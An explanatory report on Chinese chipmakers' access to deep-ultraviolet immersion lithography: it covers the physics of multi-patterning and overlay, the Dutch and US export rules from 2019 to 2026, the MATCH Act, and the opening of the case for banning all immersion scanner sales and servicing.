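# China's access to DUV lithography machines: export controls, smuggling, and extra fabs as an answer to low chip yields

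## How immersion lithography makes advanced chips

Lithography is the chipmaking step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The most capable DUV machines, immersion scanners, work at 193 nm and keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon, which lets them print finer detail than "dry" machines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newer technology, works at 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has barred their sale to China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers therefore make AI chips with immersion scanners, which costs more and produces more defective chips than using EUV.

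The United States and its allies have restricted some immersion scanners too, and the debate in 2026 is over whether to block the rest. That debate depends largely on how many of these machines China has, how many more it can smuggle, refurbish or build, and how far extra factories can make up for the chips that fail. These numbers matter because printing patterns too fine for 193 nm light takes extra work.

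### Wafers, layers and dies

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc that is 300 mm across in modern plants. The fab builds circuits on the wafer in layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. Small vertical plugs called vias connect one level to the next.

To pattern a layer, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and loads it into a scanner. The scanner is essentially a projector, according to ASML's *Lithography principles*. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, the optics shrink the image onto the wafer, and the machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists a fourfold reduction and a maximum printed field of 26 by 33 mm for this immersion model, which China could still import in 2026. A developer then washes away part of the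 photoresist, and a plasma etches the pattern through the openings into the material below. The fab strips off the remaining resist, deposits fresh material and starts on the next layer. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. Apple's A14 phone processor is about 88 mm², according to figures in Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*. Large AI dies are several hundred square millimetres, and the scanner's field limits them to 858 mm². Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work.

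A node, such as "7 nm" or "5 nm", is the name of a manufacturing generation. Engineers instead compare processes by pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. The half-pitch is half that distance, and it equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making chips for other firms, the tightest metal wires have a pitch of 64 nm in the 16 nm process, 40 nm in the 7 nm process and 28 nm in the 5 nm process.

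### The companies

ASML and Nikon of Japan are the two established makers of immersion scanners, though Nikon is a distant second. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90%, while AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) puts it at 98.7%. René Raaijmakers, founder of the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, considers Nikon's machines at least as capable as ASML's, and cheaper. But Nikon is held back because a new supplier's scanner has to print patterns that line up with those from the ASML machines already on the factory floor, which takes years of calibration and software work (Raaijmakers, *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, 2026).

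The central Chinese company is SMIC, the country's leading foundry (a manufacturer of chips that other firms design). Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, designs the Ascend AI chips and is SMIC's main customer for advanced production. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, and YMTC makes flash memory for storage.

Memory makers also need immersion scanners, but they have less use for EUV. In *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), the pseudonymous lithography engineer Graphien wrote that flash makers will never need EUV because they add capacity by stacking layers, and expected DRAM makers to manage without it for several more generations. Memory makers' scanners still matter for AI because their owners or the government could move them to print processor layers, a possibility the research firm SemiAnalysis raised in early 2023. The comparison throughout is TSMC, which began 7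 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips.

### What one exposure can print

The Rayleigh equation sets the smallest feature a scanner can print:

**CD = k₁ × λ / NA**

CD, the critical dimension, is the feature size. For a row of equal lines and gaps, it is the half-pitch. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and it falls as engineers find ways to print smaller features with the same optics. ASML gives the physical limit of k₁ as 0.25.

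An immersion scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has an NA of 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.28, which is demanding but workable in a factory, the smallest half-pitch it can print in one exposure is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so the finest lines repeat about every 80 nm. Even at the physical limit, the pitch would be 71 nm. ASML rates the NXT:1980Di at 38 to 40 nm, depending on how the light strikes the mask, and the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Lithography* (2011) chapter had already put the single-exposure limit at a half-pitch of 40 nm.

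The same equation shows how the generations of machines differ. The apertures for the dry machines come from SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV, krypton fluoride laser | 248 nm | 0.93 | 75 nm |
| Dry DUV, argon fluoride laser | 193 nm | 0.93 | 58 nm |
| Immersion DUV, argon fluoride laser | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm |
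| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 11 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

EUV machines do not quite reach those last two values in production. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yang, Ren et al., 2026) uses pitch limits of 26 and 16 nm, or half-pitches of 13 and 8 nm.

Dry and immersion machines at 193 nm use the same light, but immersion machines have water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at that wavelength, which raises the highest practical numerical aperture from 0.93 to about 1.35. It can also cause defects, because a fast-moving wafer pulls bubbles into the water and leaves droplets behind. According to Raaijmakers, the first wafers that research institutes exposed on ASML's prototypes had more than 30,000 defects each. ASML needed years to eliminate them.

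An immersion scanner cannot directly print the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process. The half-pitch is 14 nm, which would require a physically impossible k₁ of 0.10. Printing lines at twice the final pitch, 56 nm, and then doubling their number would raise k₁ to 0.20, which is still under the limit. Printing at four times the final pitch, 112 nm, gives a comfortable k₁ of 0.39, so a fab without EUV can make the process work by dividing the pitch by four. There is also a method for dividing it by three, but the k₁ of 0.29 is only just printable. The 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7 nm process needs only halving, though the resulting k₁ of 0.28 is barely above the limit.

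### Dividing the pitch

Multi-patterning builds one fine layer out of several coarser steps. The simplest version, called litho-etch-litho-etch, splits the pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer with new resist, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Two passes at an 80 nm pitch make a 40 nm pitch, and three make about 27 nm. Each extra pass needs another mask, exposure and etch, and its lines have to land exactly between the existing ones.

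Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids most of that alignment. Abercrombie (2015), in *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One*, walks through a common form of it:

1. The fab prints every second line with a first mask and etches it into a hard layer, which leaves a row of ridges called mandrels.
2. It deposits an even film over everything, including the sides of the ridges.
3. It etches straight down. The film disappears from the flat surfaces and survives as thin walls, called spacers, on both sides of each ridge.
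4. It removes the ridges. Two walls now stand where there was one ridge.
5. It prints a second mask, the block mask, to cover the places that should have no wire, then etches trenches between the walls and fills them with copper.

The ridges and the thickness of the film determine where the walls stand, so the fab never has to fit one set of lines between another. With ridges every 80 nm, each trimmed to 20 nm wide, a 20 nm film gives walls and gaps of 20 nm throughout. But the process is sensitive to errors in width. If the ridges come out at 22 nm, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm, an unevenness that engineers call pitch walk.

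Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer cycle twice, with the first set of walls serving as ridges for the second. To reach 28 nm, the fab prints ridges every 112 nm, which produce walls every 56 nm and then lines every 28 nm. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a working flow for transistor fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current. The flow began with an immersion exposure at a 90 nm pitch, which SAQP reduced to 22.5 nm. The researchers deposited silicon dioxide, etched it with a fluorine plasma and removed the ridges with an oxygen plasma. After a cleaning step, they repeated the cycle, using a chlorine plasma for the second removal, and then transferred the pattern into the silicon. They measured an average pitch walk, or unevenness in line spacing, of only 0.5 nm. Larger pitch walk is an inherent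 risk of the method, however, because an error in the width of the first printed lines makes the spacing of the final lines uneven.

A similar flow from the toolmaker TEL uses one immersion exposure, two spacer depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. SemiAnalysis describes quadruple patterning as four lithography layers that must line up, which fits four rounds of litho-etch better than SAQP. SAQP mostly adds deposition and etching. But it leaves the wafer covered in long unbroken lines, so the fab has to print one or more cut masks to divide them into separate wires.

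| Method | Finest pitch, starting from 80 nm | Exposures, with one mask each | Spacer depositions | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Litho-etch, two passes | 40 nm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Litho-etch, three passes | 27 nm | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| SADP | 40 nm | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SAQP | 20 nm | 1, plus cuts | 2 | 6, plus cuts |

Exact counts differ from one fab to another.

### Overlay, and how a misplaced pattern kills a chip

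Overlay is how accurately one printed pattern lines up with the one beneath it. The scanner finds the earlier pattern and exposes the new one on top, and a separate tool then measures the remaining error.

At a 28 nm pitch, wires and gaps are each about 14 nm wide. If the mask for a via of the same width lands 5 nm off centre, the via's contact with its wire shrinks to 9 nm and its resistance rises, while the insulation between the via and the next wire also shrinks to 9 nm. A larger error makes the via miss its wire, which leaves the circuit open, or touch the next wire, which causes a short. A misplaced cut can slice into a wire that should be whole or leave metal where there should be a break. In litho-etch-litho-etch, a shift of the second mask brings every wire on that mask closer to one neighbour. SADP protects only the edges that spacers define. Where the second mask defines an edge,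 a shift in that mask changes the width of the line, as *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) illustrates.

Yang and colleagues simulated wiring with pitches between 24 and 34 nm, adding random errors in mask position, line width and film thickness. They rejected any result with an edge more than 3 nm out of place in one direction or 0.5 nm in the other. They chose these thresholds for exploration, and fabs may use different ones. ASML lists the NXT:1980Di's overlay error as up to 1.6 nm when the same machine prints both layers and up to 2.5 nm when two matched machines do. An error of 2.5 nm would use up most of a 3 nm allowance, leaving little room for other errors.

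ASML has steadily reduced its machines' overlay error, from 3 nm in the NXT:1950i of 2010 to 1.4 nm in the NXT:2000i and 1 nm in the NXT:2050i, according to Raaijmakers in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* page lists 0.9 nm for a single machine and 1.3 nm for matched machines. Customers with EUV machines also wanted lower overlay error, because their immersion layers have to line up with their EUV layers.

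The NXT:2000i has the same aperture and resolution as the NXT:1980Di, and its gains come from a better alignment sensor and a flatter wafer table. For the NXT:2100i, ASML used 12 colours of light instead of 4 to read the alignment marks, measured more marks on each wafer, added a device that corrects distortion in the lens and held the mask at a steadier temperature. The latest model, the NXT:2150i, has a diamond wafer table and copes better with the heating of lens and mask, which together give a further 15% improvement on finished layers, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i*.

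A fab with older machines can make up some of the difference. According to Graphien, it can send a wafer through the same scanner for every critical layer, measure more alignment marks, run the machine more slowly, or strip and reprint any layer that came out badly. All of these take scanner time. A fab that reprints 30% of its layers needs about 30% more scanners for the same output. Graphien judged in 2023 that the NXT:1980Di, used this way, was no obstacle at all to 7 nm production.

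Overlay error also makes dry scanners a poor substitute for immersion scanners. SemiAnalysis calculated that a dry 193 nm machine with SAQP could, on resolution alone, reach the 40 nm pitch of a 7 nm process. But ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470*, the first dry scanner to get below 4.5 nm of overlay error on finished layers, still has far more overlay error than the immersion models.

### What EUV saves

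For straight parallel lines, immersion lithography with SAQP can reach a finer pitch than a standard EUV machine with one exposure. Yang and colleagues put the limits at 20 nm for SAQP and 26 nm for EUV, and they rate the cost of the SAQP layer as medium and that of the EUV layer as high. EUV machines cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to the American Enterprise Institute, but they shorten the process. The chip analyst Dick James estimates that at a pitch of about 30 nm, a single EUV step replaces either SAQP or three rounds of litho-etch, plus a couple of cut masks.

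In December 2019, TSMC published a graph comparing the number of masks its 5 nm process needed with and without EUV. *TSMC Details 5 nm*, from WikiChip Fuse, estimated from the heights of the bars that the process used about 81 masks with EUV and would have needed about 115 without it. TSMC's 7 nm process, which had no EUV, used about 87. If a dozen EUV layers account for the difference of 34 masks, each EUV mask replaces nearly four immersion masks. A TSMC diagram of one wiring layer, reproduced in Draper (2020), *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform*, shows a single EUV mask replacing five, with a shorter production time and fewer defects. The 115-mask process was hypothetical, and TSMC had an incentive to make EUV look good, but EUV clearly reduces the number of masks needed.

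The gap between DUV and EUV is smaller at 7 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs roughly 19 multi-patterning masks up to the second metal layer, against about 10 for TSMC's EUV version. Only the dozen or so most critical layers need double or quadruple patterning, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab uses 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

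Scanner time is only part of a wafer's cost. SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling the lithography bill on a 14 nm-class process would make each wafer about 19% more expensive, an increase that Chinese state subsidies could already cover. Dies that fail during production are a separate loss, and each added exposure, deposition or etch step raises the risk of failure.

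## What the export rules ban, license and leave open

Export controls on lithography machines depend on wavelength, resolution and overlay. As of December 2026, the Dutch government does not let ASML sell China EUV machines or its best immersion scanners. It licenses two older immersion models case by case and leaves dry machines uncontrolled. The United States pressed for most of these limits, and US law can restrict a Dutch machine even where Dutch law does not. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use that authority to end all immersion scanner sales to Chinese-owned fabs.

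### From EUV to immersion scanners, 2019 to 2023

The Dutch government bans EUV exports to China by refusing to license them, not through a separate law. The Netherlands belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on lists of civilian goods with military uses and require licences to export them. The list includes any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which covers EUV. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one EUV machine to China. The Trump administration lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch government did not renew the licence when it ran out in June 2019, before the machine had shipped.

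The same list did not cover immersion scanners, although fabs were already using them to print half-pitches of about 40 nm. Wassenaar members also control scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less, but they calculate that size from the Rayleigh equation with k₁ fixed at 0.35, which gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner (0.35 × 193 nm / 1.35).

The US rules of 7 October 2022 targeted factories more than machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, required a licence for American equipment going to any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, meaning logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS also barred US citizens and residents from supporting such fabs without a licence. ASML could keep shipping immersion scanners because it assembles them in the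 Netherlands and they contained too little American content to fall under US law at the time.

The Biden administration asked its allies to follow, and in January 2023 it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. From 1 September, the Netherlands required them for immersion scanners with an overlay error of 1.50 nm or less, measured on a single machine. The NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nm, therefore needed a licence, while the older NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm, did not.

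On 17 October 2023, BIS extended its controls to the older model. It lowered k₁ in the resolution formula to 0.25, which gives 36 nm for an immersion scanner and 52 nm for a dry one. Immersion machines now met the 45 nm test, while dry machines still did not. BIS then set two bands of overlay error for immersion machines. The first, up to 1.50 nm, matched the Dutch rule. The second, above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm, covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The still older NXT:1950i, at 3 nm, falls outside both bands.

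### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

US export law always covers goods that leave the United States. It can also cover a machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands, in two ways.

One way a foreign product can fall under US law is through its American content. For products bound for China, this normally happens if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value, a threshold that lawyers call *de minimis*. If a $60 million scanner contains $9 million of such parts, their share is 15%, and ASML needs no US licence under this rule. In October 2023, BIS cut the threshold to zero for scanners in the second overlay band if they were going to a fab that makes advanced logic chips, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring the whole machine under US law. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list.

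The other is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with specified American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with them, even if the goods contain no American parts. BIS used a version of the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. On 2 December 2024 it issued a version for chipmaking tools, which can cover a tool because it contains a chip made with American technology. Chipmakers almost everywhere use American design software and production equipment, so nearly any modern tool would qualify.

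BIS exempted more than 30 countries from the 2024 version, including the Netherlands and Japan. The United States therefore claims the legal power to stop ASML's sales but has left most of the decisions to the Dutch government. If the United States withdrew the exemption, ASML would have strong reasons to comply. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a foreign toolmaker that violates the rule can lose access to American technology, be fined and even have its assets seized.

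### Licences since 2024

The Dutch government had given ASML licences to ship restricted scanners until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partially revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China. Bloomberg reported that US officials had asked ASML to cancel some of those shipments. Later that month, ASML said it did not expect to get licences to ship the NXT:2000i or newer models to China in 2024. It also expected to be unable to sell the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to a handful of advanced Chinese fabs.

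For the next eight months, two governments controlled ASML's immersion sales. The Netherlands required export licenses for the NXT:2000i and later models, while the United States required them for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i bound for advanced logic fabs. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced that it would add the two older models to its own list the next day. Under the exception in the US rule, ASML could then apply to The Hague instead of Washington for those licenses.

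On paper, the Dutch licence requirement is wider than the US one, because it depends on the machine's specifications and applies to exports outside the European Union generally, whereas the US licence depended on what the fab made. In practice, the Dutch government's decision depends largely on the buyer. In April 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) described the restriction as a licence requirement for shipping the more advanced models to certain Chinese companies. ASML could still sell immersion scanners to other parts of the Chinese market.

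The US rules of December 2024 also added 140 entries to the Entity List, a register of companies and sites that cannot receive goods under US jurisdiction without a licence. BIS marked some advanced fabs on the list for tighter restrictions that also cover less advanced tools.

Later changes affected lithography less directly:

- From 1 April 2025, the Dutch government required licences for more kinds of measuring and inspection equipment.
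- In August 2025, BIS withdrew standing permissions that had let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese fabs. It later replaced them with annual approvals.
- In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this rule that November, for one year, as part of a trade truce with China.

### What a Chinese fab can buy

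This is the position on 9 December 2026 for a Chinese-owned fab buying from ASML.

| Machine | Who licenses it | What the fab can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch government | None |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Dutch government, since September 2023 | In practice none, since the start of 2024 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Dutch government, since September 2024 | Available under licence for mature chips; an advanced fab can expect a refusal |
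| Dry DUV | No licence for the machine type | Generally available |

The Dutch government can still stop an individual shipment of an unlisted machine, for instance if it suspects military use. US law also applies to a dry scanner if it contains enough American parts and the buyer is on the Entity List. Nikon needs a Japanese licence to export scanners that meet Japan's thresholds.

The rules for the NXT:1980i are the hardest to follow, because they have changed twice and depend on the buyer. Suppose two Chinese fabs each order one of these scanners, which has less than 25% American content. Fab A makes 7 nm processors and is on the Entity List. Fab B makes 28 nm chips for cars and is not on the list.

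| Date of order | Fab A, listed, 7 nm | Fab B, unlisted, 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Early 2024 | US licence needed, refusal expected | No licence needed |
| December 2026 | Dutch licence needed, refusal expected | Dutch licence needed, approval possible |
| Under the MATCH Act as introduced | Refused | Refused |

Both fabs could expect a refusal today if they ordered an NXT:2000i. Fab B's chance of approval for the older model depends on its stated purpose, since its scanner would be identical to the one Fab A cannot buy. The Dutch government must therefore judge whether the machine will stay at Fab B and keep making the chips the buyer named.

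### Servicing

Scanners need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing can affect machines that China already owns. The US rules of October 2022 covered servicing as well as sales. American toolmakers cannot maintain equipment in an advanced Chinese fab without a licence, and ASML initially told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted US citizens and residents who work for ASML and other companies based in allied countries.

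Van Gerven reports that the Dutch government still allows servicing and repair in China. Fab A could not buy a new NXT:1980i in December 2026, but ASML could still maintain one that the fab had bought in 2022.

The bill's sponsors object to this difference. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the Nebraska Republican who leads the Senate bill, calls it "allied asymmetry" because foreign companies supply tools and servicing that American companies are not allowed to. The office also objects to "entity-based gaps", which let restricted companies buy through subsidiaries and front companies.

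### What the MATCH Act would ban

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170, with a Senate companion, S. 4281, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). A congressional inquiry had already called for a complete ban on sales of immersion machines to China. Negotiators have since softened the bill, but the April text shows most clearly how it would work.

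US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) combines a ban by machine with a ban by factory. The machine ban applies to the whole of China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It names all DUV immersion scanners, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", and so abolishes the distinction between the NXT:1980i and the NXT:2000i. It also names three groups of tools other than scanners:

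- machines that etch and fill the vertical connections through a silicon chip, which makers of stacked memory need
- cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures
- tools that deposit cobalt.

Anything that already needed a licence for every destination in one of these countries would stay under control.

Dry scanners are not named, but officials would also have to restrict any tool that no listed country makes both in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. They could conclude that dry scanners meet this test. The same provisions cover components, so a Chinese company could not avoid the ban by importing a scanner's parts separately.

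The factory ban covers more goods. It would stop shipments of any item that US law can reach, whether or not the item is on the list of critical machines. A "covered facility" is either a fab in one of the listed countries that makes advanced chips or a facility with ties to certain companies. Those companies include five chipmakers. The bill names Huawei and the foundry Hua Hong, and covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier defence law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* also counts five companies that the bill would restrict by statute. The bill covers every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment too.

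The text covers these companies' factories regardless of what they produce, so a SMIC plant that makes only 28 nm chips would lose access to new tools and servicing along with SMIC's 7 nm lines. It also covers any facility that one of the companies has ever owned or controlled, as well as their partners in joint ventures, research agreements and "similar" arrangements. Read literally, the wording on partners is not limited to factories in China, so a foreign company with a Chinese research partner might have to show that its own plant was not covered.

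Foreign-owned fabs already in China are largely exempt. A Samsung or SK Hynix memory plant there could keep importing immersion scanners as long as it existed when the bill became law and its owner and ultimate parent remained based outside the listed countries. A new foreign-owned fab would not qualify, nor would an existing one sold to a Chinese company.

The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether provided on site or remotely. The countrywide controls apply to both sales and servicing, so under the April text ASML would have to stop maintaining immersion scanners at Fab B as well as Fab A. The arguments for and against the bill both depend partly on how quickly those machines would deteriorate, which is disputed.

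### The 150 days for allies

Under the April text, the US government would first ask allies to adopt the controls themselves. If they did not, it would impose the controls on the allies' companies.

| Time after enactment | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Open talks with allies that make the equipment |
| 60 days | Send Congress a list of critical machines and covered facilities |
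| 90 days | Brief Congress on which allies have not acted |
| 150 days | Certify that all the allies have adopted the controls, or name those that have not and extend US controls to them |
| Up to 240 days | Do the same, if officials have granted the single 90-day waiver |
| 5 years | The act expires |

If the president signed such a law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with the waiver. To grant the waiver, officials would have to certify that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equally strict rules. Because Chinese fabs would have months of warning, officials would also have to report on what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

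The House text requires allies to put the controls into effect within 150 days, and progress alone would earn them only the waiver. The sponsors' summaries make the deadline sound easier to meet. According to both the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts and the Office of Representative Maggie Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the United States would act alone if allies could not "demonstrate progress" by then.

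If an ally missed the deadline, the bill would set the US-content threshold at zero and apply the foreign direct product rule, including its provision on tools that contain a chip made with American technology. It would also let officials restrict how foreign companies use American components that are already under US jurisdiction. ASML could then need American permission for a sale that the Dutch government had approved. If the Netherlands later adopted equivalent controls, US officials could lift their own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the Dutch had weakened theirs.

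According to ChinaTalk, the United States used to adopt stricter rules first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up. The Dutch rule of 2023 came almost 11 months after the US rule that prompted it. The bill would replace this open-ended diplomacy with a fixed deadline and leave officials little freedom to make exceptions.

### House and Senate versions

As introduced, the House and Senate bills had the same structure and the same 150-day deadline. ChinaTalk found only slight differences, mainly of tone. The clearest is that the House bill lists 15 Chinese companies, including the toolmakers SMEE, NAURA and AMEC, while the Senate bill names five chipmakers. Much of that difference is symbolic, because the House list appears in an opening statement of opinion with no legal force. The binding part of the House bill names or refers to five chipmakers, as many as the Senate bill,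 and also covers Chinese toolmakers as a class.

The bills agree on immersion scanners, and Fab B could not buy one under either version. The summary from Senate Democrats describes a countrywide ban that covers, at a minimum, immersion lithography and cryogenic etching tools, for both advanced and older kinds of chips.

The sponsors began narrowing the bill within two weeks of introducing it. A narrower version that Reuters saw on 16 April still contained the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines, Freifeld reported. A House committee later approved the bill by 36 votes to 8.

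### Progress in the 2027 defence bill

Sponsors of export-control bills often attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, members moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, and Beijing protested, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

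The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The bill's place in the defence package still looked uncertain on the morning of 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had called the bill too broad and said it might have to wait until the following year.

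The bill text released later that day included the MATCH Act, so the reports of a postponement were out of date within hours. The text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is time-stamped 5:30 p.m. on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld confirmed in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the MATCH Act was one of three chip measures in the package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include all three, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

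The version in the defence bill is weaker than the one from April. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy now. His description is consistent with a ban on the remaining immersion scanners, but it is unclear whether the bill keeps the strict servicing terms, the 150-day deadline or the broad definition of a covered facility. Those provisions determine how much the law would affect machines already in China.

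The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to both chambers for final votes, Techkoll reported. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), published the same day, said a vote could come that week. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to lobby against the measure. He put the chance of it passing at more than 90%, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma* (2026), published on the evening of 9 December. At that point the MATCH Act was not law, and ASML could still sell the NXT:1980i to Chinese fabs that obtained Dutch approval.

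## The case for banning all immersion scanner sales and servicing

Supporters of a complete ban believe that the immersion scanners China can still buy have undone much of what the EUV ban achieved. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute made this case in April 2026, the month the MATCH Act reached Congress. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had already recommended a broader version of the same policy in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), after an inquiry into the five largest makers of chip equipment. The Center for Technology and Statecraft also wants to ban exports of all immersion scanners to China, according to Tom's Hardware.

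Their argument has five premises:

1. Lithography is the part of chipmaking that China would find hardest to replace.
2. The immersion scanners still on sale can make advanced chips.
3. Governments cannot rely on what Chinese buyers say they will do with a scanner.
4. Scanners already in China need foreign servicing to keep working.
5. A country's supply of computing power affects its military and economic strength.

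Supporters want to ban all sales and servicing of immersion scanners. They think licensing sales to harmless fabs would not be enough, because officials cannot trust what buyers tell them. They also think China already owns too many scanners for a ban on new sales alone to work.

### Why they single out lithography

China was trying to build its own immersion scanners long before the export controls. An official roadmap from 2015 called for producing them domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. According to the Select Committee, no Chinese company had a commercially viable version of either machine at the time of its report. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls lithography the "Achilles heel" of China's chip ambitions. Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, but mainly in equipment other than lithography.

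Part of the difficulty is that a Chinese rival has to reproduce the specialised parts that other companies make for a scanner, as well as the scanner itself. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it could not really stay in business without them.

Chinese production has started on a small scale. In July 2026 The Information reported that China planned to make five immersion scanners that year and 20 in 2027, according to Euronext (2026). ASML shipped 131 in 2025. Lithography therefore still looks like a bottleneck for the next year or two, but a ban will achieve less as Chinese output grows. *Lithography War*, a critical account of the policy, describes officials in Washington as working on the assumption that time is running out (@lithos_graphein, 2026).

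### What the scanners make, and for whom

Few people dispute that immersion scanners can make advanced chips. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%, but they think SMIC and Huawei will absorb the cost. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) told Congress that the same kind of machine can make 28 nm chips, which are legal to supply, and 7 nm chips, which are not.

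It is harder to show what buyers do with the machines. The Select Committee found that China bought 26% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newly restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. The buyers said they wanted the older machines for mature chips. The committee suspects that some are going to advanced fabs, but says only that China "could be diverting them". The figures would also fit a rush to build 28 nm fabs before the rules tightened again.

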